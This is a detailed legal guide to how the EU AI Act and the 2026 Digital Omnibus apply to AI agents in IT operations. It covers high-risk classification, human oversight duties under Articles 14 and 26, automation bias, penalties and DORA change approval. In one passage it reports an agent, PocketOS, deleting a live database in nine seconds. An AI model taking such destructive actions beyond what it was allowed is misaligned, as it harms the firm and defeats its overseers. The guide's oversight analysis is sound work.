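The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that reads logs and issues commands easily fits this definition. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. An executor that only follows fixed rules is probably not an AI system.

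An agent that qualifies as an AI system has limited duties attached to it on that basis alone. For example, transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. The human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A firm that builds its own agent is usually both provider and deployer.

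An AI system can be high-risk in two ways:

- Under Article 6(1), it is a safety component of a product that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an independent body.
- Under Article 6(2), its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III, which spans eight areas, among them critical infrastructure, employment and access to essential services.

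Annex III is a closed list, so a system whose use is not on it cannot be high-risk by the second route, even if a mistake would be very expensive.

A system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Vendors often advertise agents for almost any task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in one line of the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting job applications. Taken literally, the draft could make many general-purpose agents high-risk, so a company should read how the vendor describes an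 agent before assuming it is an ordinary IT tool.

### When the rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

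Companies therefore have no duties under Article 14 or 26 yet, but a firm that signs a three-year contract for an agent now will still be using it when the rules take effect.

### The draft guidelines on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure looks like the Annex III area most relevant to IT operations, because it includes critical digital infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, an AI system must meet two main conditions to fall under this entry, and few operations agents will meet both.

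The agent must be a safety component. In a draft, the European Commission interprets this to mean that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. The draft lists six ways a system can do this: detecting danger, detecting maintenance needs that would lead to danger if ignored, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing the consequences of harm, or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

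The system must also be for use by an organisation that an EU member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a law on keeping essential services running. The digital services covered include cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, domain name services and public telecoms networks. A designated organisation may keep its status secret from suppliers and require by contract that the agent meet the high-risk rules. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) calls this a "narrow gateway" and notes that an identical system is outside the category if a company without that status uses it.

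The Commission's only example of a high-risk AI system in digital infrastructure is one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not high-risk, because they improve the service without directly protecting anyone. Systems used only for cybersecurity, such as one that detects unauthorised access, are not high-risk either. An agent that only installed security fixes, like those for PHP in October 2026, would presumably not be high-risk for the same reason.

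The boundary is less clear for systems that monitor equipment. The draft counts detecting worn parts as a safety function, but its examples leave out AI that predicts maintenance needs for roads and gas pipelines. On electricity grids, AI that finds anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, while AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not. The Commission wants providers to consider whether a backup safeguard would prevent the harm anyway, which explains some of these differences but not all. A provider with a borderline product could find an example to support either answer.

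#### Are the guidelines final?

The guidelines were still a draft on 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) reports no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the rules take effect.

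Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that disagrees with that reading should document its reasons.

### Human approval does not remove high-risk status

A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an engineer approve every action. In the Commission's view, a system's class depends on its purpose, which approval does not change. The law requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so adding it cannot remove a system from that category.

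Human involvement can matter indirectly, by helping to show that a system's own task is limited enough to be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that only do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. The law blog *Data Protection Report* (2026) gives the example of AI that schedules job interviews. A provider using the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. It cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their behaviour or reliability. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

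Whether a system advises or acts can still affect its purpose. In the Commission's examples, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic is not, partly because the analysis does not directly trigger changes that affect safety. A provider that turns the analysis tool into an agent that controls the lights has changed its purpose, even if the agent prompts a person for approval.

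Splitting the work between several agents does not by itself take them outside the rules. If one agent scores engineers on how quickly they close tickets, another ranks the tickets by urgency, and a third matches engineers to tickets, the Commission would assess them as one system because together they influence decisions about individual workers. An agent that only backs up the ticket database would stay outside the rules as long as it is separable from the others and its output does not affect who gets the work.

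### Did the Omnibus change what a safety component is?

The Omnibus changed the definition two months after the Commission published its draft. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under the new text, however, a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

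The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Under paragraph 1b, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The exclusion fits the Commission's draft well, but the exception in paragraph 1b does not, because the draft mainly considers what a system protects, while paragraph 1b depends on what happens when the system fails. For example, a cloud operator might use an agent to save electricity by turning down the cooling in a data centre. The agent isn't there to protect anything, so under the draft it would probably be excluded. But if it turned the cooling down so far that equipment caught fire, staff could be hurt, and paragraph 1b would seem to include it. An independent sensor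 that restores the cooling at a set temperature would make such a failure less dangerous and strengthen the case for excluding the agent.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover an agent that could damage only property. The definition mentions property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If the worst the cooling agent could do was ruin some servers, a lawyer could argue either way. The final guidelines should address both points, since the draft guidelines were written for the old text.

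### Is the narrow reading right?

The main objection to the Commission's reading is that failures of digital infrastructure rarely cause direct physical harm. Under the draft, an agent that could delete the configuration of a large cloud region, and so leave hospitals and shops without their systems, would count as an operations tool, while an agent in charge of one building's fire alarm would be high-risk. According to Recital 55 of the Act, this part of Annex III addresses failures that could endanger lives on a large scale and also cause appreciable disruption to social and economic life. The draft quotes both concerns but bases its test almost entirely on physical harm.

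The requirement for a designation is open to a similar objection. A fire spreads just as fast in a data centre that the government has not designated. The condition has a basis in the Act, which takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, but a company could buy a dangerous system and have no obligations under this entry because of a ministry's decision.

The narrow reading also has good arguments behind it. The law uses the term "safety component", which comes from product safety, and an outage that injures nobody is not a safety failure in the ordinary sense. Lawmakers also narrowed the term. Recital 7 of the Omnibus says the old definition could make systems high-risk when their actual risks did not justify it.

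High-risk status also creates a lot of work for the provider, which has to manage risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system or have it assessed, and register it. Applying all this to every ticketing tool at a cloud company would add little safety for the effort, and other EU laws already deal with outages and cyberattacks. The Commission reviewed the high-risk list on 22 May 2026 and found no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That is weak support for the draft because the Commission had itself published the draft three days earlier.

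The narrow reading is convincing for tools that sort tickets or predict load, but much less so for an agent whose failure could cut off a service that people's lives depend on, because paragraph 1b does not require the harm to start with damage to a building. A designated cloud operator that hosts an emergency call system should work out what would happen to callers if its agent failed, rather than rely only on the draft's example about network optimisation.

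### Five agents classified

| Agent | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks after the payments firm's database | No | Its purpose is not an Annex III use |
| Optimises a cloud operator's network | No, under the draft | It improves performance and protects nobody directly |
| Controls a data centre's fire protection | Yes, if the operator is designated as critical | It directly protects people and the building |
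| Assigns work to engineers from their individual behaviour | Yes | Annex III covers this kind of worker management |
| Alters a credit-scoring system | Depends on what it alters | Routine maintenance is separable from scoring people |

#### The payments database

The database agent handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone, and the infrastructure listed in Annex III does not include payment services. Losing the old customer references could therefore cost the firm a lot of money without making the agent high-risk. This assumes that the provider describes the agent as a database tool. If the provider also sells it for recruitment, the firm should ask which uses the provider's documents cover.

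#### The cloud network

Under the draft, the oversight rules do not cover the network optimiser, even if the operator is designated as critical and the agent acts without approval. Its risk class could change if the provider gave it other tasks, such as managing the cooling.

#### Fire protection

The fire protection agent closely matches the Commission's example. It would probably be high-risk even if it only adjusted the temperature at which the alarm goes off, because it would then control another system that performs a safety function. The Article 6(3) exemption is unlikely to apply, because directly protecting people is more than a narrow or preparatory task.

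If the operator has no designation, the agent falls outside this part of Annex III. It could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and the later date of August 2028 would then apply. An operator that wants to keep its ordinary operations agent outside the rules should use a separate agent for fire protection, because a single agent doing both jobs would have a high-risk purpose.

#### Assigning work to engineers

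The Commission gives ticket management as an example of a system that is not critical infrastructure, but the same tool can be high-risk under the employment entry. *Data Protection Report* explains that the draft leaves out systems that assign tasks by neutral factors such as availability or location. Systems that assign them by a worker's responsiveness or reliability are high-risk. The employment entry therefore doesn't cover an agent that sends a database fault to whoever is on call, but it does cover one that sends the fault to the engineer with the best record of fixing faults. The second agent also profiles people, so it cannot use the exemption.

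A company can make an AI system high-risk by accident. Suppose a manager tells the payments firm's general operations agent to give urgent jobs to "the most reliable people". That instruction could change the agent's purpose enough to make it high-risk, and under Article 25(1)(c) the firm would then take on the duties of the system's provider. The original vendor would normally have to help the firm with documentation and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

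### When an agent alters a credit-scoring system

Suppose the payments firm also lends to individuals and bought an AI system to score their creditworthiness. That system is high-risk under Annex III, though one that scores only companies is not. When an agent changes the credit-scoring system, the firm needs to consider the agent's status under the Act separately from the effect of the change.

Whether the agent is high-risk depends on how directly its work affects the scoring. Moving the software to a larger server or repairing a backup is separable from deciding who gets credit. But if the agent adjusts the scoring weights every night in response to recent defaults, its output affects each applicant's score. By the Commission's reasoning on linked systems, the agent and the scoring system would probably count as one high-risk system in that case.

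An agent that is not high-risk can still make a change with serious legal consequences, such as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change to an AI system, after it is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

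| Change by the agent | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Moves the scoring software to a larger server | Very unlikely, if the scores stay the same |
| Retrains the model by a method the provider planned and assessed | No, if the result stays within the plan |
| Adds customers' purchase history as a new input | Probably, because it could affect accuracy and bias |
| Uses the scores to rank job applicants | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

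#### When does the firm become the provider?

Under Article 25(1)(b), a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. This applies even if an agent made the change, since the agent acts for the firm. The firm takes on the conformity assessment and the other provider duties, which are far heavier than a deployer's. The company that sold the system is no longer the provider of that particular copy, but it must share what it knows about the system's limitations and failures and give access for testing. If the firm built the scoring system itself, it was already the provider, so the modification adds work but doesn't change its role.

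The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until it publishes them, cases like the added purchase history will be hard to decide with confidence.

#### When does transitional relief end?

Article 111 exempts Annex III systems put into service before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, which is out of date because the Omnibus moved it.

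The timing of a change can therefore matter as much as its content. Suppose the scoring system goes live in March 2027. If the agent adds purchase history in November 2027, the relief continues, but the same change in January 2028 probably ends it. The change is probably also a substantial modification, so one request that looked to the reviewer like a new column in a table could take the firm from having no high-risk duties for this system to having all of a provider's duties.

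Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design rather than substantial modification. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance, which suggests that bug fixes and new servers do not trigger the duties. Recital 39 of the Omnibus is stricter in one place, where it ties the relief to a design that "remains unchanged", but it then says that a significant change triggers the duties.

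An agent can also change a design gradually. Over six months it might replace two inputs and the rule for missing data, each in a separate request that nobody would call significant. The firm should compare the live scoring system with the version that was in service on 2 December 2027, just as it checks for harm from many small operational changes. Before the executor runs any request that affects the system's inputs, model or purpose, the firm should also send it to someone who can judge its legal effect.

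## What must a deployer do under the AI Act's oversight rules?

From December 2027, a company that uses a high-risk AI agent must follow the provider's instructions and assign suitable people to oversee the agent. It must also monitor the agent, keep its logs and report serious incidents. It does not have to approve every action unless the provider's instructions require it or the risk makes it necessary. A company whose agent is not high-risk has none of these duties, but it must already help its staff understand AI.

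The main rules are in Articles 14 and 26, and the Omnibus changed neither. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since 27 July 2026.

Suppose the payments firm's lending business buys an agent like the one described earlier, which adjusts the credit-scoring weights every night. This agent is probably high-risk, whereas the firm's database agent is not. The vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

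### The provider designs, the deployer assigns people

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. That aim does not cover the firm's own losses, so overseers could protect every loan applicant from unfair treatment and still let through a change that takes the lending website down for a day.

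The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a limit on how far the weights can move in one night, and ask the deployer to have a credit analyst compare the new weights with the old ones each morning.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions, so a vendor's recommendation can become a legal duty. If the instructions require a person to accept each new set of weights, the deployer must have someone do so, and it may not switch on an autonomous mode just because the product offers one. The deployer can still decide how to organise the work.

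The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these words. For the scoring agent, they could mean the following:

| Requirement | What would meet it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | An analyst who understands credit risk and can read the weights | An engineer who can only confirm that the job ran |
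| Training | Practice with this agent's known errors | A general video about AI |
| Authority | Power to reject the weights on the spot | Having to wake a director first |
| Support | Enough time, test results and someone to ask | Fifty other approvals in the same hour |

The overseers must be natural persons, so an AI reviewer cannot fill the role. It can screen the agent's changes, but a person still has to oversee the result.

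Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of whoever wants the change. A manager whose bonus depends on loan volume could oversee the agent if they had the skills and authority, so separation of duties has to come from other rules or the firm's own policy.

### When a company builds its own agent

If the firm develops the scoring agent itself, it is both provider and deployer. Its developers have to design the agent so that people can oversee it and write the instructions for its use, and its lending staff have to follow those instructions.

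When both teams work in the same building, they may be tempted to skip the written instructions. Suppose the developers know that the agent misjudges people with less than six months of credit history, but mention this only in a meeting. An analyst who joins a year later will not know to look for the problem, and the firm would struggle to show an inspector what its overseers were supposed to do.

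Most firms will build such an agent on another company's model, so they will need a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help they need to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official amendments, includes an exception for suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not for general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus also made a breach of the duty to have this agreement punishable by a fine. A firm should therefore check a model vendor's standard terms before it starts building, because it may have little bargaining power afterwards.

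If analysts find the approval screen confusing, a firm that is both provider and deployer can change it within days, while an ordinary deployer has to ask the vendor.

### What must overseers be able to do?

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. For the scoring agent, the vendor could state which data the agent sees, which borrowers it scores least accurately and how much the weights normally change in a night. The screen could then flag an unusual change. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends in a non-binding guide that systems present this information differently to technicians and business staff. In its example, a system that grants social aid shows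 officials in plain language how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families received similar results.

**Awareness of automation bias.** The Act stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, such as an agent that proposes changes and waits for approval. An on-screen warning would be the weakest way to comply. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes a deliberate mistake to test whether users notice, as with seeded errors. A deployer could ask for this mode before buying, since it may be hard to add later.

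**Interpret the output.** The scoring agent's output is a change, so overseers have to understand its effects. An analyst would learn very little from a list of 40 altered weights, even though it is complete. Rerunning last month's applications with the new weights would be more useful, because it would show how many people would have received a different answer and whether they were mostly young, foreign-born or self-employed. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the outcome to change.

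**Override.** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. An analyst could keep yesterday's weights, send applications to loan officers or restore an older version. If faulty weights led to 120 refusals over two days, restoring the old weights would not help those applicants. The system should therefore record which version scored each person, so that the firm can find and reconsider the affected applications.

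Overseers must be able to intervene or to **halt the system in a safe state** with a stop button or a similar procedure. The scoring system's safe state is the last complete set of weights that someone accepted, because it should never stop with only half of the new weights in place. An agent that controls fire protection in a data centre can't be switched off safely until an ordinary alarm has taken over.

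### Does every change need approval?

Article 14(3) of the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which the deployer uses it. The Act does not require a person to approve every action. AESIA says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise, the more checks and governance a system needs.

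The vendor might let the scoring agent's small adjustments within a tested range take effect immediately, with an analyst reviewing them each week. Larger adjustments would wait for approval, and the agent would not have permission to add new inputs.

Article 14(5) requires two competent people to confirm a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Lawmakers can waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The explicit rule for one kind of system suggests that lawmakers did not intend a general approval requirement. Proportionality can still make approval necessary when an agent acts with little supervision and its mistakes could do serious, lasting harm to people, because anything weaker is unlikely to be effective.

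A lender that approves the weights may still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this can happen even when the lender complies with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. They rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the EU Court of Justice asked whether an automated score had decisively shaped the final decision, even though someone else formally made it. If loan officers nearly always follow the score, the lender must also meet the data protection rules.

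### Monitoring, incidents and records

Article 26 also sets out what the deployer must do before, during and after use.

| When | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the system at work | Tell workers' representatives and the affected workers |
| When the system makes or helps make decisions about people | Tell those people that they are subject to it |
| Throughout use | Monitor the system as the instructions describe, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
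| When normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
| After a serious incident | Inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| For at least six months | Keep the automatic logs that it controls |

The duty to suspend can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Suppose the agent keeps proposing weights that penalise recent immigrants, and an analyst notices and rejects the weights each time. The firm may still have to suspend the agent, because the next analyst could miss the problem. The firm therefore needs another way to score applicants, such as a fixed set of weights, and should test it beforehand.

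A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be such a breach if the scoring agent led the firm to discriminate illegally against applicants. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duty. The deadline is usually 15 days, but two days for disruptions of critical infrastructure. A firm that built its own agent reports directly to the authority.

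The deployer must keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though data protection law may set a different one. If applicants can challenge a refusal after a year, a firm that deletes its logs after seven months would be unable to explain what happened. The firm should also keep records that the system does not generate automatically, such as an analyst's written reasons for accepting a change, even though the rule does not clearly cover them. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the contract should give the firm access to the logs.

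The notice to workers matters most for an agent that assigns jobs to engineers based on their past performance. The firm must inform the engineers before it starts using the agent. Article 26 does not give them a veto, though national employment law may require the firm to consult their representatives.

#### The rule for financial institutions

Under Article 26, a bank or other financial institution that complies with EU rules on internal governance also meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system. It keeps the system's logs with the records that financial services law requires. It must still follow the system's instructions and assign competent overseers.

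It is less clear whether the concession also covers suspension and incident reports. They appear in the same subparagraph as monitoring, but the concession refers only to "the monitoring obligation". A lender should assume it still has to suspend and report.

Under Article 27, before first using a system to score individuals, a lender must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a questionnaire to help with this assessment. Under the Omnibus, a firm can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

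### What are the penalties?

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 is €3 million instead of €15 million. National authorities can also issue warnings and take other non-monetary measures.

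Two authorities may supervise the same agent. If a vendor built both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the vendor. National authorities supervise the firm that uses the agent, unless that firm belongs to the vendor's corporate group. They also supervise the vendor if the agent is high-risk because of its role in critical infrastructure.

### The literacy duty that already applies

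Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, so it covers the payments firm's database agent. It took effect in February 2025 and originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

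The Omnibus states that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and was a burden, particularly for smaller ones. The new text still requires companies to consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. It also covers people outside the company who operate the system on its behalf, such as contractors.

Engineers who approve database changes need more specific training than employees who use a chatbot to draft emails, for whom a short course on AI in general might be enough. The engineers need to know, for example, that the agent has access to only 90 days of logs and that its confident summary is not evidence. An hour on the agent's past mistakes would probably help them more than a day on the history of machine learning.

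Article 4 is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million ceiling, so penalties for breaching it mostly depend on national law. Article 26 sets a much stricter requirement for high-risk systems. Overseers must have the necessary competence and training, and a firm cannot defend itself by showing that it offered a course.

### A draft standard, but no guidelines yet

The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has officially listed a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft's contents. DIN accepted public comments until 7 October 2026.

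The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It also covers how quickly people must react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, and how to deal with overloaded overseers. These are the right topics for agents, but the final requirements could still change.

The standard will help providers more than deployers. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That includes a firm that builds its own agent. A firm that only buys one can still use the standard to write questions for vendors, such as how the provider tested for automation bias. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight, was also a draft when DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on it.

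The Omnibus added a requirement that the Commission issue guidelines on Article 26, but the law sets no deadline for them. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of these by early December 2026. Its draft guidelines from May cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them. Until new guidance appears, deployers have to decide for themselves how much training or support is enough, and should record their reasons.

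### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will try to meet the requirement by simply telling users that the bias exists. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a bad change when tired.

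They also argue that the law puts the duty on the wrong party. The provider controls the interface, but workload, training and accountability depend mostly on the deployer, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Even if the scoring agent's vendor designed an excellent screen, the firm could still give one analyst 300 approvals a night.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a provider has to reduce automation bias, not just mention it. They also read the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support as including measures against the bias. This reading makes good sense of both provisions together, but no court has tested it. A provider could object that Article 14 only requires it to "enable" awareness of the bias, and that it should not be fined because a customer runs exhausting shifts.

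Enforcement would be difficult even under the stricter reading. One mistaken approval does not prove automation bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records to see, for example, whether someone approved complex changes within seconds. A firm would have much better evidence that its oversight works if it measured its catch rate and found it was high.

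It can also be unclear whether an overseer made a mistake. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. With such small numbers, the overseer may still reasonably judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's rule. An analyst would face the same problem with the scoring agent's weights.

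Overcorrecting for automation bias can also cause harm. A provider that wants to protect itself could show so many warnings that overseers reject good outputs. The deployer would then face delays, and applicants might not get loans they should have received.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The draft standard appears to partly do this, because it has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness. Testing for the bias is better than only warning people about it, but Langer and colleagues point out that a compliance checklist could include many details, from the skills of each overseer to the maximum length of a shift. The firm will have to set many of these itself.

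### Can anyone stop a fast agent?

The other criticism is that stopping and reversing are weak protections against an agent that acts in seconds. If an agent applies ten changes a minute and an overseer takes 90 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, 15 changes will already have taken effect. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database in nine seconds.

Reversal can also come too late, for example if a refused applicant has already lost a house.

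However, stopping and reversing are only two of the five abilities, and the provider has to choose measures that suit the system's autonomy. A stop button does not make oversight effective if nobody can press it in time. The provider could instead slow the agent down, apply changes to a few cases first, or hold them for an hour before they take effect. A one-hour delay would give the overseer in the example ample time to cancel all 15 changes.

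The law is also flexible about who carries out the measures. Article 14 requires a provider to build them in only when this is technically feasible, but otherwise the provider must identify measures that the deployer can carry out. A provider cannot declare real-time control impossible and do nothing more, though the draft standard's category of retrospective review might tempt some to do so. Later review is reasonable for small, correctable errors, but it does not protect against irreversible harm.

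Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how to handle a high-risk agent's action that is too fast to stop and impossible to reverse. The two sensible options are to have a person approve the action beforehand or to make sure the agent cannot take it. A deployer should ask the vendor to list every such action and state which option applies to each. If the vendor has no answer, the firm can withhold the access rights those actions require.

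## What other rules already require approval of changes?

EU financial law already requires the payments firm to test, approve and record its database agent's changes, even though the AI Act's oversight rules do not cover the agent. The same requirements would apply if an engineer made the changes. Other companies have similar duties under cybersecurity law, government contracts, payment card contracts or the rules for auditing company accounts. These rules differ in how independent the approver must be, and most do not specify whether the approver must be human.

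### Financial firms in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (also abbreviated DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), as the act is formally known, requires firms to ensure that all changes to their IT systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". Managers must also approve the change process itself, according to the text in ISO Docs' *Article 9, Protection And Prevention, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*.

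"All changes" includes the phone number index, so the agent needs some form of approval before building it. But Article 9 does not explicitly require separate approval for each change. A firm can probably approve a narrow class of changes in advance, as companies do with standard changes, if it can show who approved the class and what limits they set.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is also binding law. Article 17 applies to changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security settings. For the request to drop the customer reference column, it would work roughly like this:

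| What Article 17 requires | What the payments firm could do |
|---|---|
| Check security requirements and the effect on existing security measures | Find out whether any fraud check relies on the old reference |
| Keep approval independent of requesting and implementing | Have someone outside the support tools team decide |
| Record the purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome | Put these in the change record before the decision |
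| Test and finalise the change in a controlled way | Run the yearly tax report on a test copy |
| Set out how to abort or recover, and who is responsible | Save the values and name the engineer who would restore them |

In an emergency, a firm may approve a change after making it. The firm must have adequate safeguards in place when it makes the change, and must afterwards document, reassess and approve it, including any temporary workaround. A bank could therefore have installed the PHP fixes of October 2026 within the hour and completed the approval the next day.

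#### How independent must the approver be?

Article 17 is stricter than ordinary separation of duties because the function that approves a change must be independent of both whoever requested it and whoever makes it. The engineer who told the agent to fix the slow search is a requester, so their click on the agent's permission prompt cannot count as the approval.

The regulation does not define how far apart the functions must be. A teammate with a separate approval role might formally be independent enough, but the case is weaker if both engineers report to a manager who wants faster searches. According to Recital 17, the separation exists to keep the evaluation objective and prevent conflicts of interest. Google's researchers found no evidence that formal approval from outside the team reduces failures, so a sensible firm would have a knowledgeable colleague check the details first and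 then let an independent approver decide.

#### Test data and access rights

Article 16 allows a financial firm's test systems to hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised customer data. The firm can use real data on a specific occasion for a limited time, but the relevant function must approve this and the firm must report it to its IT risk staff. The firm therefore has to disguise the records or get that approval before anyone rehearses dropping the column on a copy of the live database. Careless disguising could make the tax report fail for reasons unrelated to the dropped column, for example if the same customer receives different references in two tables.

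The firm also has to review source code with both static tests, which examine the code, and dynamic tests, which run it. These rules also apply, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff outside the IT department develop or manage. If someone in finance has an agent write a small program that calculates merchant fees, the program still has to be tested, even though no software engineer was involved.

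Under Articles 20 and 21, firms must identify each person and system that gets access, and give them only the rights they need. Firms must also be able to identify which user took each action. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the log may not show which of them deleted the column. Firms must also avoid combinations of access rights that would let someone bypass a control, such as permission both to submit a change and to alter its approval record.

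The act has a simplified version for certain smaller firms, including payment institutions exempt from full authorisation. Article 38, found in GraceGRC's *RTS ICT Risk Management*, still requires these firms to have a documented procedure for all changes. Article 17 and its independence rule are part of the full version.

### Cloud companies and other digital providers

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive applies to changes made by an agent that optimises a cloud operator's network, even though the agent is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft AI Act guidelines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* sets detailed rules for cloud services, data centres, content delivery networks, managed IT services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, and domain name and trust services.

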